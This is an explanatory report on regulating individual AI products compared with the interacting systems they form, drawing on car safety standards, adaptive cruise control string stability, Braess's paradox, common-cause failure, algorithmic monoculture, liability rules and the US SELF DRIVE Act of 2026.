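# Regulating individual AI products compared with regulating the systems they form together

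## What is the difference between regulating a product and regulating a system?

Governments regulate both individual cars and the traffic they form together. A new car has to meet standards for its brakes, tyres and crash protection, and the manufacturer is responsible for meeting them. Once the car is on a public road, traffic rules such as signals, speed limits and road closures apply as well. These rules deal with how thousands of vehicles affect one another, so an engineer couldn't work out where a town needs a traffic light by inspecting a single car.

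Lawmakers face a similar choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can regulate a single AI model or product, the company behind it, or the larger system that many products form when they interact. The choice matters more as businesses and private users start to use AI agents, which are programs that act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Agents from different firms have begun to interact, and products that each pass their own tests may still produce a bad result together.

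### Rules for products and rules for systems

Product regulation sets rules that each model, device or application must satisfy, regardless of what else it will encounter in use. Its basic tool is the standard, a required level of performance that an inspector can test. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards for cars. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that, by statute, these standards must be practicable, serve a need for safety and use objective terms. In a notice on its testing procedures, NHTSA (2020) described them as the threshold that a vehicle must attain "at a minimum".

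In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve them before they go on sale. This is called self-certification. Manufacturers must use "reasonable care" when they certify, and breaking the rules can bring civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. According to VDA, the German car industry's association, the current EU regulation also requires authorities to make regular spot checks on vehicles already on the market.

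Recalls deal with problems that surface later. A manufacturer whose product has a safety defect must tell the owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. In the American scheme this duty extends to equipment that no standard covers, so a recall can deal with a danger that nobody had thought to write a test for.

System regulation sets rules for the joint behaviour of many products, which form an interacting system together with their users and shared infrastructure. It often relies on a system operator, a body that monitors the interacting system as it runs and can give orders to participants, such as an air traffic control centre or the control room of an electricity grid. Its tools include caps, which limit a total, such as the number of aircraft that may land at an airport in an hour. Buffers are reserves that are paid for in the hope that they won't be needed, such as spare generating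 capacity. An emergency stop halts activity across the whole system, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a steep fall in prices.

Product rules apply wherever the product is used, while system rules change with the place and sometimes with the hour. A brake standard applies to a car on every road, but a speed limit depends on the road, the school beside it and the usual traffic, and a road can be closed even to a car in perfect order. The line between the two can look blurry because a speed limit binds each driver separately, much as a brake standard binds each manufacturer.

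### Interface rules and company-level rules

Interface rules are requirements that apply to each product but exist for the sake of the system the products form together. Alongside brake hoses and tyres, NHTSA's list of regulated equipment includes reflective warning triangles, which help other drivers avoid a broken-down car, and rear impact guards for trailers, which protect the people in a car that runs into the trailer from behind. In electricity, a rule on how a solar inverter must behave during a grid fault is also an interface rule. A regulator can check an interface rule on a test bench, like any product rule, but writing a good one requires understanding the whole system.

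The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a US bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, contains an unusually direct interface rule. The maker of an automated driving system would have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including the ability to comply with any applicable state or local traffic law.

Company-level regulation, also known as entity-based regulation, covers how a firm manages risk across everything it builds and runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) separates the trigger of such a law, which decides who falls under it, from its substance, which is what the law requires. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a model-based trigger that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An entity-based trigger would depend on the firm instead, for example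 on its yearly spending on AI research and development. The substance of an entity-based law also focuses on the firm's conduct. The paper gives the example of watching for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems, a duty that doesn't depend on the properties of any one model.

Some laws regulate AI at the level of the company. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which base their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states that had enacted statutes on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI by August 2026. A company-level rule covers much more than a product rule because it applies to all of a firm's models and to how its staff handle them. But it applies only within that firm, and when the products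 of several firms interact, no single firm knows how they affect one another.

### From one model to a population of agents

The boundary between product and system is less obvious with AI than with cars, but a shopping agent helps illustrate it. Suppose a user tells the agent that their washing machine has broken and asks it to find and buy a new one for under $600.

The lowest level is the model, in this case a large language model that takes text in and puts text out. It cannot buy anything by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the "harness" and "scaffold" that a developer has to add. The harness is software that runs the model in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The scaffold gives the model tools and services, which for a shopping agent would include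 a web browser, a memory of the user's preferences and a means of payment.

The second level is the product, which combines the model, harness and scaffold. Two firms can build quite different products on the same model. For example, one firm's harness may ask for the user's approval before every payment while the other's never does, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this difference.

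The third level is one firm's group of agents. The firm might use one agent to search, another to compare offers and a third to pay, and it might run thousands of copies of each. Reid and colleagues call two or more agents a multi-agent system if they can affect what each other does or knows. A message between them is enough, and so is a file that both can read and change. Copies of one design count as separate agents because each runs with its own information about its own task. The firm can inspect, change or switch off every agent in the group.

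Anthropic tried a small version of this on the selling side when it had its model Claude run an office vending machine, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. Claude lost money in the first trial, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later the company repeated the experiment with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. The same set-up, still under Anthropic's control, did badly with different customers at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

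The fourth level is the open population, which consists of shopping agents from many firms, the shops' own sales and pricing agents, and whatever else is online. Reid and colleagues divide such populations by how much governance the participants share. In a federated setting, several organisations have agreed to common rules, for example when a marketplace sets conditions for every agent that trades there. In an open environment, there is no central authority, and an agent may know nothing reliable about the agent it is dealing with. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of the study, compares the federated setting to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because a shared framework connects them.

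A firm can reach the fourth level without choosing to. A shop may believe it runs one customer-service agent for human customers, but if a customer sends their own agent to talk to it, the shop's system now includes an agent that nobody at the shop governs. Open populations of agents are still new, and their first members may well be agents that no firm invited. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that as of mid-2026 organisations seldom connected their own agents on purpose, but consumers' agents were starting to appear as users of firms' services.

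The four kinds of rule apply differently to this example. The requirements for shopping agents in the table are invented for illustration and are not existing law.

| Kind of rule | On the road | For shopping agents | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product regulation | Brakes must meet a performance standard | The agent must ask the user before spending more than a set sum | The maker of the product |
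| Company-level regulation | A carmaker must keep safety records and report early warnings of defects | The developer must write and follow a risk plan for all its models and agents | The firm's management |
| Interface rule | Trailers must carry a rear impact guard | The agent must tell every shop that it is an agent, and for whom it acts | The maker, following a shared specification |
| System regulation | Signals, speed limits, road closures | A marketplace operator may pause all automated buying during a price spike | A system operator or public authority |

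### Terms that cause confusion

The term "AI system" in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is easy to misunderstand because it refers to a single product. Article 3 defines it as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Under the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. The single shopping agent would therefore normally count as an AI system, while the marketplace full of agents is a different thing. When European officials speak of regulating AI systems, they mostly mean regulating products, so "interacting system" is a safer term for a whole made up of products that interact.

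The second expression is "systemic risk". To a banker, it suggests trouble that spreads from one institution to the next until the financial system fails. In the EU AI Act, it means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The harm may affect society as a whole, and the definition requires that it can spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. But the Act attributes the risk to a model's capabilities and places the corresponding duties on that model's provider. If thousands of ordinary shopping agents together drove up the price of washing machines, the result would be systemic in the banker's sense but hard to fit into the Act's definition.

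American debates also involve preemption, in which national law displaces state or local law. If Congress passed a statute on advanced AI with a broad preemption clause, the state laws in California and New York could lose much of their force. Preemption matters to the choice between regulating products and regulating systems because different governments are often responsible for the two kinds of rule, as they are for American cars.

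A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The British government's AI Security Institute works from a military standard that requires the argument to hold "for a given application in a given environment". The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for every automated driving system. The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, state the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, set out its hazard analyses, and argue from all this that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The environment is harder to describe in a safety case for a shopping agent, because much of it consists of other firms' agents, which can change overnight.

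### The question between the levels

Few writers want to regulate AI at only one level. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour company-level rules for the most advanced developers but leave a role for rules on models and uses. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise laws centred on single models and products, but they consider the model the most reliable place to stop an agent from reproducing sensitive training data. Writers disagree about how much to emphasise each level and what rules at that level should do. The answers depend on which harms those rules can address, who can enforce them and at what cost.

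If a shopping agent misreads a listing and orders forty washing machines, a test of the product could catch the fault, and a regulator would know whom to fine. But agents from twenty firms could also crash a shop's website by spotting the same discount in the same second, even though each agent did what its user asked. To prevent that, somebody would need to monitor the whole marketplace and have the authority to slow the buyers. Somebody would also have to pay for the monitoring, including on the many days when nothing happens.

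## How can products that are safe one by one be unsafe together?

Twenty shopping agents can crash a website by visiting it in the same second, even if an investigator who examined each one would find nothing wrong. Engineers and economists have known about this kind of harm for decades, and much of what they know comes from roads. It can arise in several unrelated ways, and a rule that prevents one may do nothing about another.

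### Disturbances that grow from car to car

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a chosen distance from the car in front. A radar measures the gap and the other car's speed, and software brakes or accelerates the car to restore the chosen distance. An engineer testing a single car will check whether it returns to that distance after a disturbance while the car in front drives at a steady speed. If it does, the controller is locally stable.

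In a line of traffic, though, the car in front is also reacting to a car ahead of it. A line of cars is string stable if disturbances don't grow as they pass backwards along it. This depends on the gain, which is the size of a car's change in speed divided by the size of the change in the car ahead. For identical cars, the gain must be at most 1 at every frequency, from quick jolts to slow swings that take a minute. Engineers write this as |H(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω, where ω is the frequency of the disturbance and H describes how the leader's speed changes translate into the follower's.

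If the gain is 1.1 and the first car slows by 1 km/h, the twentieth car behind it slows by 1.1^20, or about 6.7 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, the twentieth car slows by only about 0.12 km/h. Yet the first follower slows by 1.1 km/h in one case and 0.9 km/h in the other, a difference a passenger could hardly notice.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives the exact conditions for local and string stability. Near steady driving, a car's acceleration is roughly *a* times the error in its gap, plus *b* times the error in its own speed, plus *c* times the change in the leader's speed. The car is locally stable if *a* is positive and *b* is negative. String stability also requires *b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*.

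In the simplest model they discuss, the car responds only to its gap and its own speed, and any positive settings pass the single-car test. To be string stable, the car must also keep a time gap at least twice its relaxation time, which measures how slowly it adjusts its speed. A car with a relaxation time of 1 second and a time gap of 1.2 seconds is stable on its own, and its gap is within the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC. But string stability would require a gap of at least 2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds, the formula gives a gain of about 1.09 for speed swings that repeat every 11 seconds.

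A short test can miss the problem because slow disturbances are the ones that grow in such models. For example, one driving rule that *NOVA* (2026) derives from recorded traffic is locally stable and damps fast disturbances, but it amplifies any that take longer than about 39 seconds. The study fitted the rule to match acceleration from moment to moment and did not reward stability in a line of vehicles.

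Cars on sale have the same weakness. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles, with each car following a lead car that made planned speed changes. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances available.

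They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 mph to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one before it, so the drop in speed grew along the line from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by more than a fifth per car on average. The last car fell below its ACC's minimum operating speed and handed control back to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, to about 33 mph.

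In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (2021), Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues ran ten cars of various brands on Hungarian test tracks and again found string instability. Early simulations had predicted the opposite, and one suggested that driver aids in a fifth of all cars could almost eliminate congestion. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial systems were still not string stable. They attribute this to slow response times, which result from manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving.

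Human drivers amplify disturbances too, so adaptive cruise control (ACC) may not have made traffic worse. In a Japanese experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues warn that ACC may still do better than people, but they left that comparison for later work.

A fault that does little harm in one car can do much more in a line of cars. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) describe a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) that could not hold a constant speed. Behind a steady leader on German motorways, its speed swung by slightly less than 1 metre per second about every 27 seconds. This is strictly a fault in the single car, but a small one, and removing it would have saved about 1% in fuel. The researchers then simulated a line of ACC cars behind a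 leader with the same flaw. The average strength of acceleration and braking rose by 50% in a line of five cars and by 111% in a line of twenty. The simulation could overstate the effect, because real cars may not respond to such small changes, but on the road the car behind the faulty one did not damp the swings.

Longer following distances steady traffic but reduce the number of cars a motorway can carry, as *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* points out. A manufacturer has little reason to accept that trade-off to benefit drivers further back. Ciuffo and colleagues note that vehicle regulations usually ignore effects on traffic, and they call for a string-stability requirement. This would be an interface rule, since it applies to each car to benefit the cars behind it.

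Such a rule now exists for some driver aids. New amendments to UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, include string stability among their aims, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R171* (2024). The amendments have been binding since 26 September 2025 on the countries that apply the regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025).

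### Choices that are best for each driver

Drivers can also slow one another down by each taking the route that is fastest for them. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip take longer, a result now called Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B starts with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and ends with a narrow one that takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

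The government now opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it needs about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others soon follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the narrow road to A takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on the wide road to B. The same is true of the second half of the trip. Everybody therefore ends up on both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes, so nobody does, although closing the shortcut would save everyone 15 minutes.

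If these drivers follow a navigation app, its advice is correct for every user every morning. The app would get a perfect score on an accuracy test, and a better app would only make the drivers settle into the 80-minute trip sooner. Lawsuits wouldn't help either, because no driver has done anything wrong. The remedy has to come from someone who can change the drivers' options, such as a road authority that closes the shortcut or charges a toll for it.

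If travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road can increase the total travel time by at most a third. Real examples are harder to interpret. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, but some people give up trips when a road disappears, which could also have reduced congestion.

The argument applies not just to roads but wherever participants share a resource that gets worse with use and each pick what is best for themselves. Fire sales, which the section on finance describes, work in a similar way. A bank that sells assets to protect itself lowers the price of those assets for every other bank.

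### Failures with a shared cause

Many units can also fail at once, without affecting one another, because they share a component, supplier, update or design. This is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose a city has 1,000 traffic lights, and each fails independently on one day in a thousand. On average, about one light fails per day. On roughly 37% of days none fail, and on the worst day in three years perhaps five or six do, which a repair crew can handle. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 1 in 10^3000.

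Now suppose the lights are identical and every failure comes from the same software fault, which hits them all at once. On 999 days out of 1,000 no lights fail, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do. The city still averages one failure per day, and an inspector who tests a single light will measure a failure rate of 0.1% in both cities, however long the test runs.

The difference matters if many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over time. If each failed light cost the city $100 and did no other harm, the two cities would pay the same over the years. But a city can manage far more easily with one light out than with all of them out, because its repair crews, police and alternative routes are meant to handle a few failures at a time.

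Not every failure has to come from the shared fault. If it accounts for only one failure in ten, the whole city still goes dark once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. If all the failures were independent, that would essentially never happen.

AI products can fail from a shared cause in many ways. Agents from different firms may run on the same model, so a flaw in the model or an outage at its provider could stop all of them at once, even if each firm tested its own product carefully. A later section covers robotaxi stoppages, which show what happens when many vehicles stop at once on public roads.

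A regulator can address part of this with product rules, such as requiring each traffic light to flash amber when its software fails. But the regulator would also need to know how many lights depend on the same supplier, and no single product's file contains that information.

### One good algorithm for everyone

Writers on algorithms often use the farming term "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects all of them at once, as a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that even without such a failure, a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall once everybody uses it.

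In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or buy a more accurate ranking produced by a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its list who is still available. If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

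An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Only one of three applicants is good. A firm's own evaluators rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and last 15% of the time.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first finds the good applicant 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm has an easier choice, between the good applicant and one other, and chooses correctly 70% of the time. Together the firms hire the good applicant in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list, so the second firm does not reassess applicants the first one passed over. The good applicant is among those two names in 70 + 15 = 85% of cases.

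But the firms won't go back to their own evaluators. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good applicant, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and second.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 42.5% each instead of 44%. The total is highest, at 91%, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the firm without it would do worse than its rival.

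Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers many kinds of ranking. However accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt whatever its rival does, even though the total value of the people hired would be higher if neither did. The theorem has two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. The other is that a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

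The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm that chooses second then does better with its own ranking, because its rival has already taken the first name on the shared list. The next step is to raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluators. At that point the firm gains nothing by adopting the algorithm, but the rival's adoption hurts it, because a more accurate rival leaves worse applicants behind. The same holds for the rival, so both firms are worse off than if they had kept their evaluators. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but their combined outcome is still worse than if both had kept their evaluators.

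This result shows that such losses are possible, but it gives little indication of how common or how large they are. In the invented example, the loss is three percentage points, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the good applicant first more than 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of algorithmic monoculture.

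Their measure of welfare also counts only the quality of the people hired. An applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges may be rejected by every employer, a separate harm that *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines. Both problems are difficult for a regulator who certifies the algorithm, because it is more accurate than what it replaces.

### More units under the same standard

Total harm is the harm per unit multiplied by the number of units, but a product standard limits only the harm per unit. If a new standard halves the accidents per trip and people then make three times as many trips, the total number of accidents rises by half.

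Legal scholars discuss this as the difference between care and activity level. Care is how much someone does to make each trip or product safer, and activity level is how many trips they make or products they run. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compares two rules for deciding who pays after an accident. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

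Strict liability and negligence can both lead an injurer to take the right amount of care. If x is the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it would cause, the right amount minimises x + p(x)h. Strict liability makes the injurer pay for both the care and any harm, so they choose that amount. A court applying negligence can require the same amount, and the injurer will usually comply to avoid paying damages.

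Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of a risky activity. Suppose a company runs delivery robots with all proper care, and each delivery still causes an average of $2 of harm to passers-by. One delivery would earn the company $1.50. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for the harm, so it makes the delivery and society loses 50 cents. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the $2, so it doesn't make the delivery. It would still make a delivery that earned $3. Shavell (2024) explains that negligence fails to control participation in dangerous activities because injurers who take proper care don't pay for the harm they cause.

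A product standard has the same gap as negligence. Once a maker meets the standard, it places no limit on how many units the maker sells or how often customers use them. Strict liability can fill the gap, at least where a court can trace the harm to somebody, but it helps little with Braess's shortcut or a traffic jam, where thousands of people each add a few seconds of delay.

Volume is harder to handle when products crowd each other, because the harm from each one then depends on how many there are. On Braess's narrow road, 2,000 drivers need 20 minutes each, or 40,000 minutes in total. With 4,000 drivers, each trip takes 40 minutes and the total is 160,000 minutes. Doubling the traffic therefore quadruples the total travel time, which a test of a single car could not show.

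Volume may be a bigger problem with AI agents than with cars, since a firm with enough computing power can start another thousand copies without building anything. A later section reviews experiments on how much agents crowd, copy or provoke one another in practice.

### Groups that are safer than their members

Combining units can also make them safer. In the hiring example, two sets of evaluators who were each right 60% of the time found the good applicant in 88% of cases between them. In a traffic experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues recount, 21 cars drove around a circular track and stop-and-go waves formed. When one car switched on a controller that kept a long gap, traffic became noticeably smoother, including for the other 20 cars.

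Engineers build this kind of protection deliberately and call it redundancy. A common design uses three units and follows the majority, so the group gives a wrong answer only if at least two units are wrong. If each unit fails independently with probability p, the probability that the group fails is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first part covers the three ways exactly two units can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. With p = 1%, the result is about 0.03%, so three mediocre units are more than thirty times as reliable as one, provided the device that counts the votes works.

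The earlier figure depends almost entirely on the units failing independently. Suppose that each unit still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that hits all three together. The shared cause defeats the group 0.1% of the time, and separate failures add about 0.02%. The total is roughly 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. Adding two more units would lower it to about 0.1%, but more units could not lower it further because the shared cause would still hit them all. Beyond that point, money is better spent on making the units different from one another.

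The same arithmetic applies to a firm that has three AI agents check one another's work. The firm gets close to the 0.03% only if the agents make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. Testing each agent on its own would give the same 1% whether or not they make the same mistakes.

### When separate certificates do add up

A regulator would like to certify each product separately and conclude that the whole is safe, and sometimes this is justified. Computer scientists use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning to draw such conclusions about programs made up of many parts.

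Each certificate in this method contains an assumption, which states what the product needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee, which states how the product will behave as long as the assumption holds. Together, the certificates show that the whole system is safe if the other products' guarantees and known facts about the environment satisfy each product's assumption, and if all the guarantees together imply the safety property the regulator wants for the system.

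Suppose that a manufacturer sells a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and guarantees that if the speed of the car ahead swings by no more than 5 km/h, at any frequency, the ACC car's speed will also swing by no more than 5 km/h. In a line of these cars, each follower's guarantee meets the assumption in the next follower's certificate, however long the line is. But with a gain of 1.1, the first follower's speed may swing by 5.5 km/h. That is more than the second follower's certificate assumes, so the certificate no longer applies.

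*Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (2025) proves results of this kind for much more general chains. If each component meets certain conditions, the chain is string stable at any length, so engineers don't have to test every possible line of cars. For this sort of problem, a well-chosen interface rule can replace a lot of supervision.

Guarantees can fail to ensure safety when their assumptions are circular. Suppose the makers of two cars each guarantee that their car will drive carefully as long as the other one does. Both cars could drive recklessly from the start without breaking either guarantee, because neither assumption would ever have been true. The usual solution is to make each guarantee last slightly longer than the assumption behind it. Each maker could guarantee that if the other car has driven carefully up to now, its own car has done so too and will continue for the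 next tenth of a second. If both cars start out driving carefully, neither can be the first to drive recklessly.

The method is reliable only if somebody can vouch for its assumptions. A manufacturer can vouch for its own car's gain, but not for how many cars will be on the road next year, or that its rivals use a different chip supplier, as a calculation based on independent failures assumes. A safety case, which argues that a product is safe in a stated environment, also depends on facts beyond the maker's control.

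Suppose the shop website that crashed had been certified to handle up to 1,000 requests per second, and every shopping agent was guaranteed to send at most one per second. Together, these guarantees prove that the site will work with up to 1,000 agents. With one more, the site may fail even though every agent stays within its limit, and no maker could have known that its agent would push the total over the site's limit. The shop could restore the proof by putting surplus agents in a queue, but it could then make no promise about how quickly it serves them.

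## Who may regulate a self-driving car, and who the traffic?

In the United States, the federal government regulates the car, while states and cities regulate the traffic. NHTSA's federal standards cover the design, construction and performance of vehicles. The states license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements and write traffic laws. Cities handle much of what is left, such as parking and temporary road closures.

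Federal vehicle safety law separates these powers with a preemption clause. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. Where no federal standard exists, a state may write its own. Meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, which judges develop case by case, so an injured person can often still sue.

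### When the driver is part of the car

This division depends on each car having a human driver. If a state wants cars to pull over for ambulances, it passes a traffic law, tests new drivers on it and fines those who ignore it. NHTSA only has to make sure that the steering and brakes respond. In a robotaxi, which has no human driver, pulling over is controlled by software that is part of the vehicle, so the state's rule for drivers becomes a rule about how a product performs. A state that gives the software a driving test is therefore doing NHTSA's job. But if NHTSA judges the software, it has to decide what good driving is, which it never had to do for human drivers.

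Congress hasn't settled whether the software counts as the driver. The January 2026 discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act had a line treating the automated driving system as the driver whenever it was in control. The line was in square brackets, which drafters use for undecided text, and the bill Latta introduced in February left it out.

Some existing federal standards also require equipment that only a human driver needs. The US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Until such changes take effect, a company whose design breaks a standard needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox got one in summer 2026. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin, and Techdirt reports that Tesla had refused to take part in the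 exemption process.

### Why the first bills failed

Latta first tried to change the division of federal and state power in July 2017 with the original SELF DRIVE Act, which would have displaced state and local policies that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on self-driving vehicles. The House passed it unanimously, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

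The Senate's version, the AV START Act, also cleared its committee unanimously. As amended, it would preempt state authority once a manufacturer had sent NHTSA a safety evaluation report. One of the bill's own sponsors joined a letter asking for clearer language to preserve state and local enforcement of traffic safety laws. In March 2018 five senators, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, publicly opposed the bill. They objected to its preemption language, its exemptions from existing safety standards, and its lack of a timetable for new ones. These objections imply that states would lose their powers before NHTSA had used its own.

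Other opponents had narrower concerns. Trial lawyers worried about binding arbitration agreements, which can keep injured passengers out of court. Groups for cyclists and pedestrians wanted more protection for people outside the car, and Democrats worried that truck drivers would lose their jobs. In December 2018 the bill's supporters circulated a new draft with deadlines for federal standards and clearer preemption language, but Feinstein and two of her allies still refused to support it. Some senators considered attaching the bill to a spending package, which even Jan Schakowsky, a lead sponsor of the House bill, opposed. During a dispute over a border wall, the Senate passed a temporary funding bill without AV START.

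Latta tried again in June 2021, but the bill never left committee. By the third attempt, in 2026, companies were running robotaxis in several cities, and the Eno Center for Transportation expected both sides to use the same mishaps as evidence. Opponents can cite robotaxis that stopped during a power cut in San Francisco as a reason for local control, and supporters can cite them as a reason for national standards.

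### What the 2026 bill would require of manufacturers

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), as introduced in the US Congress, would make a safety case a condition of manufacturing an automated driving system for sale, selling it or importing it. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a separate safety case for each version of the system. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why in a report to Congress.

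No official would have to read the safety case before the cars went on the road. The manufacturer would conclude for itself that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and hand over the safety case if NHTSA asked for it. American carmakers already certify brakes and tyres this way, but a safety case is much harder to check. NHTSA can buy a car and measure whether it stops within the required distance. A safety case has no comparable pass mark, because the manufacturer chooses both the hazard analyses and the "acceptance criteria" for judging the results. The bill lets NHTSA limit that choice by setting objective requirements for what a safety case contains.

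The bill doesn't define "version", and a robotaxi company can update its software overnight. If every update counts as a version, manufacturers would have to keep rewriting their safety cases. If only major releases count, a small update that changed how every car behaves at a junction might not require any change to the safety case.

Obeying traffic law is only one of the competencies on the bill's list. The system must also be able to do all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours for which its maker designed it, and recognise when it reaches the edge of that domain. It must respond properly to pedestrians and cyclists, as well as to emergency vehicles, emergency crews and school buses. A Level 3 system, which can ask a person in the driver's seat to take over, must give that person enough warning. Level 4 and 5 systems, which need no such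 person, must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop when the trip cannot or should not continue. The list ends with a cybersecurity plan. (The introduced text refers readers to the wrong paragraph for this list, a sign of how quickly it was changing.)

All these competencies describe a single vehicle. Stopping is often sensible when one car loses a signal, but if 500 cars lose the same signal and stop where they are, they block the city even though each has reached a minimal risk condition. The bill's national crash database would probably not record the blockage, because a traffic jam is not a crash, and a reportable crash requires a serious consequence such as a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag or an injured pedestrian.

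### Fleet decisions outside the driving task

The bill takes its definition of driving from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The "dynamic driving task" includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. It excludes "any strategic function", such as scheduling trips or choosing destinations and waypoints.

For a private car, the exclusion makes sense because the owner decides where to go. In a robotaxi fleet, the company's dispatch software determines how many cars to send out, where they wait between rides and which car goes to each customer. Suppose that software sends 300 cars to a stadium with room for 60. The surrounding streets would lock up even if every car drove perfectly. The safety case would not have to address this, because the bill defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that performs the dynamic driving task, and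 dispatch is not part of that task.

SAE wrote the definition to classify technology, so the exclusion is not necessarily a favour to fleet companies. It could even help cities, because a rule about dispatch is hard to describe as a rule about the design of the driving system. This strengthens a city's claim that it may regulate dispatch.

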